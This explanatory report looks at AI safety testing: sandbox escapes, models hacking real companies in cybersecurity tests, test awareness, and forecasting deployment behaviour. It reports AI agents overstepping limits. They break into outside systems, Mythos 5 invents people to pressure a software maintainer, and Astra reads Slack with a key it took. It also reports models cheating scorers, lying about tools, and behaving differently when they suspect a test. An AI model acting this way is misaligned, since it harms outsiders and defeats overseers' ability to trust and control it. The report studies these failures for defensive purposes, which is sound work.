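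The experiment also raises the question of whether OpenAI had to remove so many safeguards. A filter that blocks hacking would ruin a test of hacking, but monitoring or an instruction to stay inside the assigned systems would not necessarily do so. OpenAI ran its action reviewer on some records of the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A test could keep both protections and still let the model attack its assigned target as hard as it can, though testers would have to check that the added instructions did not also weaken its attacks on that target.

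Alongside the later pauses in training, OpenAI has extended its reasoning monitors to all training and evaluations in which models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools.

### Six runs in 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all such tests the same day. It found six runs in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. These runs involved three organisations and three models, which were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

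The rate is 6 ÷ 141,006, or about 0.004% (one run in 23,501). A company that tests on Anthropic's scale should expect such an incident even at this rate, which would be excellent if the failure were only a chatbot's occasional rude answer. If each run has probability p of causing such an incident, the chance of at least one in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Anthropic's rate, that chance is about 35% for 10,000 runs and 88% for 50,000.

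This assumes the runs were independent, and they were not. Four of the six came from one scenario, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found and attacked the real one. Anyone repeating this scenario probably ran a much higher risk than the average.

The lower rate did not reduce the harm either. In those four runs, Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, and might never have found out without the review.

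Anthropic considers the cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model's own goals or conduct. Anthropic's prompt told Claude it had no internet access. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so Claude could easily mistake a real company's website for part of the exercise. This is a reasonable defence of the runs in which Claude never suspected anything.

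It is a weaker defence of the others. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but acknowledges that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

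### Escapes, open connections and permitted access

OpenAI's agents broke out of isolation after finding previously unknown flaws in the software meant to block their access to the internet. The remedy is stronger isolation, with several independent barriers so that a single flaw is not enough to let an agent out. OpenAI says it now prohibits high-risk test programs from reaching the internet directly or through shared services.

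Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment because the environment's connection was open. Irregular, an outside company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests, had supplied the environment. The same problem affected other developers. OpenAI's models broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company in one of Irregular's tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. Meta reported that one of its models had exploited a flaw in a third party's service after Irregular's misconfiguration gave it internet access. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* cites a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it made changes inside the company's systems. Stronger barriers around the test environment would not have helped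 in any of these tests, because someone first had to check that the internet connection was closed.

AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI recorded 19 such actions between July 25 and July 28. Most were part of one sustained attempt by Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public software project, during which it invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The agents never broke out of the sandbox. AISI had not limited where they could go online or told them what was out of bounds, and it had no monitor watching the test as it ran.

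Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are respectively thousands and hundreds of times higher than Anthropic's one in 23,501, but they come from one hard challenge with open internet access and, in some runs, a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible by the intended route. Neither AISI's figure nor Anthropic's shows how often Claude attacks outsiders in general.

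AISI also had a warning in results it published on July 21, which showed that all five models it examined had cheated in some cybersecurity tests, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how one of them, facing a task that AISI had made unsolvable by mistake, used an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, setting off a security alert. Four days after AISI published the results, the agents in its new test began acting against outsiders.

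Follow-up work in October made it harder to blame such behaviour on confusion about what is real. AISI restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier work, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked about as often as before, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. It often agreed that going ahead was harmful and then did so. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of trials, against 0–13% for three other models. Replays that start in the middle of a failing task are weak evidence of how often a model would reach that point unaided. But they suggest that the model's training mattered as well as the set-up, since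 other models in a similar position mostly did not attack.

### Who answers for an outside evaluator's environment

Anthropic wrote in the prompt that there was no internet access, but the machines, which Irregular ran, were connected to the internet. Neither company knew about the mismatch, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding and a misconfiguration. A source told Axios that the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. By this account, the internet access was intentional rather than a misconfiguration, and the mistake lay in the agreement between the companies.

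Irregular responded that the Meta case involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated hacking. That helps show how skilled the model was, but it hardly helps the company whose systems the model entered. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), OpenAI said Irregular had told it that the problems were fixed and that Irregular had added safeguards. Because three large developers relied on the same supplier, one weakness exposed all of them, and no developer could have seen the pattern from its own tests alone.

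There is a good case for holding the developer responsible to outsiders. It decides to hand over a model without filters, it knows the most about what the model can do, and it can refuse to start until someone has shown that the environment is closed. Anthropic has accepted something close to this, saying it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. It also admits that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and read the records more carefully afterwards.

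The evaluator is still responsible for what only it controls, above all the network and the power to stop a test. AISI chose the internet access for its test and has treated the failure as its own. Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately, but those systems were not monitoring AISI's test. A developer could insist on monitoring every outside test of its models, but this would somewhat reduce the independence that makes outside tests worth having. A less intrusive option would be for the developer to inspect the containment and leave the tasks and results to the evaluator.

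The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, covers tests in which organisations reduce or disable a model's safeguards. It is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, and warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends limited permissions, credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. These measures work even if the model misunderstands its situation or ignores an instruction. Duties to report an incident to a government are a separate legal matter.

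### Realistic tests and contained tests

Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but may make it less accurate. Real attackers look things up, download tools and adapt them. A model that cannot do so may fail a task it could complete with internet access, and its developer may then choose safeguards that are too weak. AISI weighed this trade-off for earlier models and says it did not revisit its judgement quickly enough as newer models became more capable.

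An unrestricted internet connection can also make the test results unreliable. An agent that finds the answer online has not shown that it can do the task, and ExploitGym's agents spent much of their effort on tricking the scorer. In such cases, tighter containment would have improved the test as well as protecting outsiders.

As a compromise, AISI decides test by test whether agents need the internet and controls which parts they can reach. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident and resumed most testing around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). A simulation may be enough for some questions. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The test put nobody outside the simulation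 at risk, and its result is evidence against the hope that newer models will simply behave better.

Testers make their imitation companies and websites as convincing as possible so that the model will behave naturally, but a model that meets many convincing imitations has less reason to believe that the next website is real. Before Mythos 5 published its package, it took even genuine security certificates as a sign that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued them. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had listed which systems were in scope. Such a list would reduce a test's realism very little, since companies normally give one to the professionals they hire to attack their systems.

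## Whether test results carry over to the released product

Developers test a model before release partly to predict how it will behave once customers have it. The prediction can go wrong if the testers examined a different checkpoint, if the product has different safeguards, if customers use it in ways the testers didn't try, or if the model behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested.

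### Testing an earlier checkpoint

In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, together with a system card. o1 scored below its trial version, o1-preview, on some of the card's tests. Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* gives an explanation from Roon, an OpenAI employee. The company had run its tests for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and the card did not mention this. Roon added that rapid progress meant the company had more cards to write, and that these tests were meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its abilities.

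The mismatch is more serious when a company uses the score to rule out danger. Advertising a score from a checkpoint weaker than the released model only undersells the product, but a company that relies on that score for safety may release a model it would otherwise have restricted. OpenAI rated o1 as low risk in cybersecurity and autonomy, and outsiders could not tell from the system card whether the released weights would have received the same rating.

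Developers now describe the tested version more often, though it is still not always the final one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the model released in September, describes the version that Apollo Research tested as near-final and representative. Readers cannot verify that a tested version is representative unless the developer also publishes a comparison with the released version. OpenAI also warns that the card's figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, so scores for GPT-5.6 Sol in two different cards may come from slightly different versions.

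*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of Astra's launch announcement and shows that the figures changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it states falsehoods, was listed as 4.2% at first, 2% later that afternoon and 4.2% again by the next evening. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking benchmark rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI then said the higher figure came from a reasoning setting that customers cannot buy.

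OpenAI's explanation was that most scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, harness and run. That is reasonable for a score near 98%, but a drop of two points roughly halves a failure rate of 4.2%. The harness can also change a score by much more than a few points. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, the organisation that runs the benchmark measured Astra at 63% with its standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one.

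The announcement also included a disclaimer that each score was the maximum at any reasoning effort. The maximum is the right figure for judging how dangerous a model could be, but it overstates the performance a customer will get with the default settings.

### The final model or a safety margin

A company can avoid the checkpoint problem by testing the exact weights it will release, but those weights may not be ready until shortly before launch. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel, told Forlini that the checkpoint, configuration and harness are typically all still changing in the last few days. That may not leave enough time for slow tests, such as those that need human experts or run an agent for a week. If the company makes a late fix to the weights, it also has to start testing again.

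The alternative is to test an earlier checkpoint and leave a safety margin. Suppose Heron's developer decides that the model needs stronger safeguards once it can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Checkpoint 5 solves 42%. If the last stage of training has never added more than ten percentage points to the scores of the developer's earlier models, checkpoint 6 will probably score well below 60%, and the developer can release it without repeating the whole test. If checkpoint 5 had solved 55%, the developer would have to test checkpoint 6 or assume that it had reached 60%.

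A margin works only if the developer knows roughly how much scores rise late in training, and a new training method can make past experience unreliable. Margins also suit abilities better than behaviour. Hacking skill usually grows during training, but another round of post-training could make a model either more or less willing to deceive its users, so there is no obvious direction for the margin. When time is limited, it is probably best to run the slow capability tests on an early checkpoint with a margin and repeat the quick behavioural tests on the final weights.

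Outside evaluators have especially little time. The table combines OpenAI's figure for Astra with testing periods from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with Claude's help and spot-checked. The table includes only evaluations with disclosed lengths, so it may not be typical of the industry.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time available or spent |
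|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work; access began 4 weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two pre-release checkpoints |
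| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most serious risks. METR's access to GPT-5 lasted almost that long, and the other access periods were much shorter. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

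### Results before and after safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish results from tests both without and with safeguards. The paper uses "pre-mitigation model" to mean a helpful-only model. Results from testing this model estimate how much harm someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past the safeguards. Post-mitigation results estimate what a user can get from the model with its refusal training and filters in place.

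Together the two results lead to four different recommendations:

| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Lacks dangerous abilities** | Probably safe to sell, and perhaps to publish the weights | Perhaps safe for now, but needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| **Has dangerous abilities** | Perhaps safe to sell with restrictions, if the company protects the weights | Unsafe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

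When a company publishes only one kind of result, readers cannot tell two of these cases apart. Bowen and colleagues found that this was common in the company reports they surveyed. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous knowledge but did not report how well the safeguards worked. Only OpenAI's o1 card gave detailed results of both kinds, but OpenAI had run those tests on the wrong checkpoint.

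The case study compared o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the ordinary products to answer. This gives a lower bound on what an unrestricted version would know. GPT-4o and o1 answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%.

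To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests of the kind someone building a chemical weapon might make. They kept the 39 that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with 50% of these and the other three models with 10–15%. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, sets purely illustrative limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. By these limits, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards, while o1 might be safe to sell if OpenAI kept its weights secure. The two models had similar knowledge scores, so testing knowledge alone would not have shown this difference.

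The gap between GPT-4o and the others is too large to be due to chance, even with only 39 questions. The comparison with the 20% limit is less certain, because if 15% means six questions out of 39, the true rate could be nearly 30%. The researchers also did not try to jailbreak the models (trick them into dropping their refusals), so a determined attacker might have got more from them.

One objection to the proposal is that a company needs only one good argument that its product is safe, so if the model cannot help build a weapon, there is no need to test whether it would refuse. Bowen and colleagues answer that a weak safeguard on a harmless model is a warning about the next model, which may not be harmless. This is a good reason to run the refusal test, but a weaker reason to delay a release over it. They also acknowledge that a helpful-only version made only for testing is another dangerous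 file to protect, and that their proposal addresses misuse by people, not misbehaviour by the model.

The same kind of comparison is useful for misbehaviour. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with and without its confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when an agent must stop and ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 3.4% to 3.0%. If OpenAI had published only the rates with the policy, readers would have known that Astra did better but not that Sol's rate was more than twice as high without those instructions, which matters to anyone using Sol under different ones. OpenAI later made a similar comparison and found that the product harness sharply reduced break-ins during ExploitGym.

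Testers who can reach a model only through the product may be unable to separate the model's results from the product's. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that older Claude models helped Anthropic's Fable with 195 of the 262 tasks in the SRE Bench benchmark because Fable refused so many. The score was 22.90% with this help and 10.69% if those tasks count as failures. A customer with the same fallback models switched on will get performance roughly in line with the higher score. Neither score measures what Fable could do without its filters, since it never completed those 195 tasks alone.

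A careless tester could miss such a substitution. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in another benchmark and handed them to Opus 4.8 midway. The notice of the switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the reply. Terms of use can also prevent a test. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the secret questions.

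### Rare failures and unusual inputs

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one out of every 100,000 conversations. Its developer tests it on 10,000 conversations that are typical of real use. The chance that every one of them goes well is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905,

so the developer has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure at all. If the public then has ten million conversations with the product, about 100 of them will contain the dangerous advice.

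The developer's clean result is still evidence against a high failure rate, because a true rate above roughly 3 in 10,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of producing it. But a rate just below that would mean almost 3,000 failures in ten million conversations. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure at the original rate, the developer would need about 300,000 test conversations.

Developers usually respond by choosing test inputs that are likely to cause trouble. This finds failures faster, but the resulting rate no longer measures how often they happen in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked how well such tests, made up of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, had predicted changes between OpenAI's models. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, extremist content in real use rose from 0.1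 to 2.0 replies per 100,000, but neither model produced any on the difficult prompts. Help with violent wrongdoing became rarer in real use but more common on the difficult prompts.

In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly seven times, about as often as a coin toss would. They are still useful for their intended purpose, which is to test how a model handles the worst requests, and OpenAI warns in its system cards that the error rates do not represent average use. A lower score on these prompts therefore does not reliably predict fewer failures among customers.

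Small changes to an input can matter as much as the choice of topic. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The first rate is about 30 times the second, so a forecast of how often Astra would do this for real customers depends heavily on how carefully they write their instructions.

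### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, the result may be a poor guide to how the released product behaves. Williams and colleagues measured this problem in GPT-5.2 in several ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written during the conversations for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test and for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how people oversee the model.

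| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with homework. The high figures show that GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked, but not that it was considering whether it was being tested while it worked.

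Newer models more often mention suspecting that they are being tested. In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, given this level of awareness and the limited time, the low rates of misbehaviour it had observed were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

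A little algebra shows why. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *r* its failure rate in those runs, and *u* its failure rate in the rest. The tester observes

observed rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

Customers mostly encounter *u*, the failure rate when the model does not recognise a test. In the worst case, the model never fails when it does recognise one, so *r* is zero and *u* equals the observed rate divided by 1 − *a*, where *a* is the share of runs recognised as tests. In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Astra had recognised half of those 10,000 runs as tests, the rate in the other half could be 0.34%, which is still low. But Apollo could count only the runs in which Astra wrote that it recognised a test. If Astra had recognised 99% of the runs, the same result would be compatible with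 a failure rate of 17% in real use.

That is an extreme assumption, and OpenAI has some evidence against it. In a simulation of work by its own staff, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, the difference was about 57%, so voiced suspicion does not explain Astra's advantage, though unvoiced suspicion might. The same system card reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessors' did, and that it has more control over what it writes. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, suggests that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

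A model that thinks it is in a test can also behave worse than it would in real use. In AISI's exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, which they were. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody is there to be harmed, the exercises overstate the danger. But models can be wrong about what is real. Mythos 5 had already published malicious software after wrongly deciding that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic released the 5.1 models in September, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company therefore treated those failures as relevant outside tests.

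### How Deployment Simulation works

A developer with an earlier product on the market can reduce several of these problems by testing the new model on what customers have already asked. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for this called Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. **Collecting conversations.** OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data for improving models, and removes identifying information. It picks user messages at random and keeps each conversation up to that point.
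2. **Writing new replies.** OpenAI discards the old model's reply, and the new model writes its own. If a user asked GPT-5.2 to look up three hotel prices and add them together, GPT-5.4 now receives the same request with the same conversation before it.
3. **Looking for surprises.** An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. **Grading.** Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each new reply for every type of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies with a given type becomes the forecast for the product.
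5. **Checking the forecast.** After release, OpenAI applies the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 types of misbehaviour. The table shows some of the rates for GPT-5.4 per 100,000 replies.

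| Misbehaviour | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was impressive because the rate had tripled. Across the GPT-5 series, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or about 7. The simulation gave the correct direction for 12 of the 13 larger changes, compared with seven for the difficult prompts.

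The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It was 21 times as common as forecast. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low for 12 of the 20 types and too high for seven. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous for a company deciding whether to release a model.

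Before seeing the results, the researchers had also predicted that their simulation would beat simply assuming that rates stay the same from one model to the next. The data did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 types, but its average score was no better. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and in those cases the older model's rate is a very good forecast. The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Large changes like these matter most, but a developer doesn't know in advance which types will have them.

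The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, before the launch. It then improved the method and registered a second set on April 20, after the launch but before looking at the results. Later it found and fixed two errors, and both corrections made its own method look worse. This is unusually open reporting for a company's study of its own products, and it makes the successes easier to believe.

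### Where the errors come from

To find out why forecasts missed, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on real conversations people had had with it. The inputs matched real use exactly, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies slightly differently from the live product, and they have since corrected it.

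Tool use is harder to reproduce in a test because a coding agent may read files, run programs and send messages hundreds of times in one task, and the outcome depends on what it finds. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses using the original record, a copy of the code and read-only access to some services. In a test with about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff, a judge model compared real and simulated versions of the same work and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

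OpenAI used the same approach to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past staff tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages without asking. OpenAI treats the comparison as evidence about internal use more than about the public product, because customers do different work.

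Replayed conversations also look much less like tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of them to be tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real use. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed staff tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mixture of models. OpenAI puts more weight on the results from the judge model, which mistook Astra's simulated work for real work 42.6% of the time. Even so, the simulation may have to keep improving to remain convincing to newer models.

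The method also misses very rare failures. A simulation of a million conversations would probably contain about ten cases of the one-in-100,000 failure from the earlier example, so it would do much better than 10,000 tests. But OpenAI says its experiments could not measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would most likely not appear, and people would still have to deliberately try to provoke it to find it.

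Outsiders also have no access to private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method correctly picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time. These results are modest, but an outside group could use the method to compare several companies' models without asking any of them for data.

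### Why past conversations may not represent new uses

People adapt their requests to what a product can do. If last year's model could not manage a company's accounts, few customers will have asked it to, so the old conversations will contain hardly any examples. Once a new model can, customers will start giving it bank logins and invoices. A simulation based on the old conversations may accurately predict how the new model behaves in them and still provide almost no evidence of how it will behave when managing accounts.

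OpenAI's evidence comes from successive models in one series that people used in broadly similar ways. Williams and colleagues caution that this evidence does not show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. New tools, world events and the school year also change what people ask. Rates often varied more while a single model was on the market than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt during those months make this hard to interpret. Using only the most recent conversations should help with gradual drift, but they can't include examples of something nobody has done yet.

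The sample for the ChatGPT forecasts also left out large parts of existing use: business accounts, conversations with attached files, the coding agent Codex and all software that other companies had built on OpenAI's models. A hospital that builds its own service on GPT-5.4 would therefore be relying on forecasts based on different users and instructions.

Records of earlier models may be least useful for predicting behavior on long tasks. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when a sandbox blocked them, so their records gave little reason to expect the escape by its long-running model.

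## What is added at release and what changes afterwards

At release, a developer adds other parts of the product to the weights, such as accounts, instructions, filters, tools and usage records. As long as the product runs on computers the developer controls, the developer can change any of these parts and the weights themselves. The product may therefore differ from the one testers examined a week earlier. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of this control.

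### A request on its way through a hosted product

In a hosted product, the weights stay with the developer and users send their requests over the internet. Suppose a shopkeeper asks Heron's public app to find out why the shop's website keeps crashing and fix it. The app first checks the shopkeeper's account, including whether it has been banned for earlier misuse. It then adds the system prompt before the request. An input filter scans the text and lets it through, since repairing a website is ordinary work.

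Checkpoint 6 now receives the request and writes a command to open the site's error log. If the shopkeeper has given permission, the harness runs the command and returns the result to the model. This may happen dozens of times before the model writes its final reply. An output filter checks that reply, the shopkeeper reads it, and the company stores a record of the exchange.

| Part | Harms it can stop | What it tends to miss |
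|---|---|---|
| Account and access rules | Use by people the company has banned or never approved | Stolen accounts; approved users who mean harm |
| Instructions | Careless replies, for example to someone in distress | Users who talk the model out of following them |
| Input filter | Requests that are recognisably dangerous | Dangerous projects split into innocent-looking questions |
| Model, with its refusal training | Harmful requests on subjects that no filter covers | Jailbreaks; requests whose purpose the model misjudges |
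| Tools and permissions | Unauthorised payments, deletions and break-ins | Harm done by the text of a reply |
| Output filter | Dangerous replies to requests that looked innocent | Harm that builds up over many replies |
| Logging | Repeated misuse, once someone notices the pattern | The first incident |

Someone who wants to break into a website they don't own may word the request exactly as the owner would. The filters and the model then have little information to distinguish the two, but a tool that works only on sites the user has proved they control would prevent the break-in. Restrictions on tools don't help against someone who only wants to read instructions for making a poison.

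Filters also block some legitimate work, and a developer must decide how much of this to accept. For the June 2026 launch of Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and for work on building frontier AI. It prioritized broad coverage over precision to launch sooner, and promised to make the filters more precise later.

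### One model as several products

Fable and Mythos are two products built on the same weights, but Fable 5 was itself more than one product, because what happened to a blocked request depended on the interface. When a filter blocked a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app told the user about the switch. In the application programming interface (API), which other companies' programs use to reach the model, the default was to return a refusal with a reason, but the programmer could choose to have an older model answer. In some other Claude interfaces, the switch was automatic and nobody could turn it off.

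Instructions can make a more serious difference. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its public chat service, and planned to address it when training later models. A company that builds a counselling app through the API writes its own system prompt. Unless that prompt includes similar instructions, the app's users may get the weaker replies, even though anyone who tests claude.ai will see the improved ones.

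### The 2026 election test

Researchers often test models through the API because they can send thousands of questions automatically and store the answers. A company can then object that the researchers have not tested its product. Anthropic made this objection before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, of seven chatbots and AI search services. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on such questions one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. When asked about Michigan's 4th congressional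 district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that IFPG had done part of its research through the API, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had separately compared Claude's API responses with those from the web interface and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since the claude.ai system prompt alone can change how the model behaves. But the spokesperson said only that safeguards "may" have been missing, while IFPG had made the comparison. IFPG's reply would be stronger with figures, because "comparable" could mean a web error rate of one in three or one in four. Even one in four would be a poor result for a voter. Anthropic could settle the matter by asking its own app the same questions and publishing the answers.

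Meta had made a similar objection in 2024, when the AI Democracy Projects and the news outlet Proof News tested five models on election questions. One of Llama 2's answers was that Californians could vote by text message. According to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, Meta responded that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that it had tried the same prompts on Meta AI, its public product, where most answers directed users to state election authorities. This was a better defence than Anthropic's because Meta had checked its product, though it didn't establish that the product's error rate was low.

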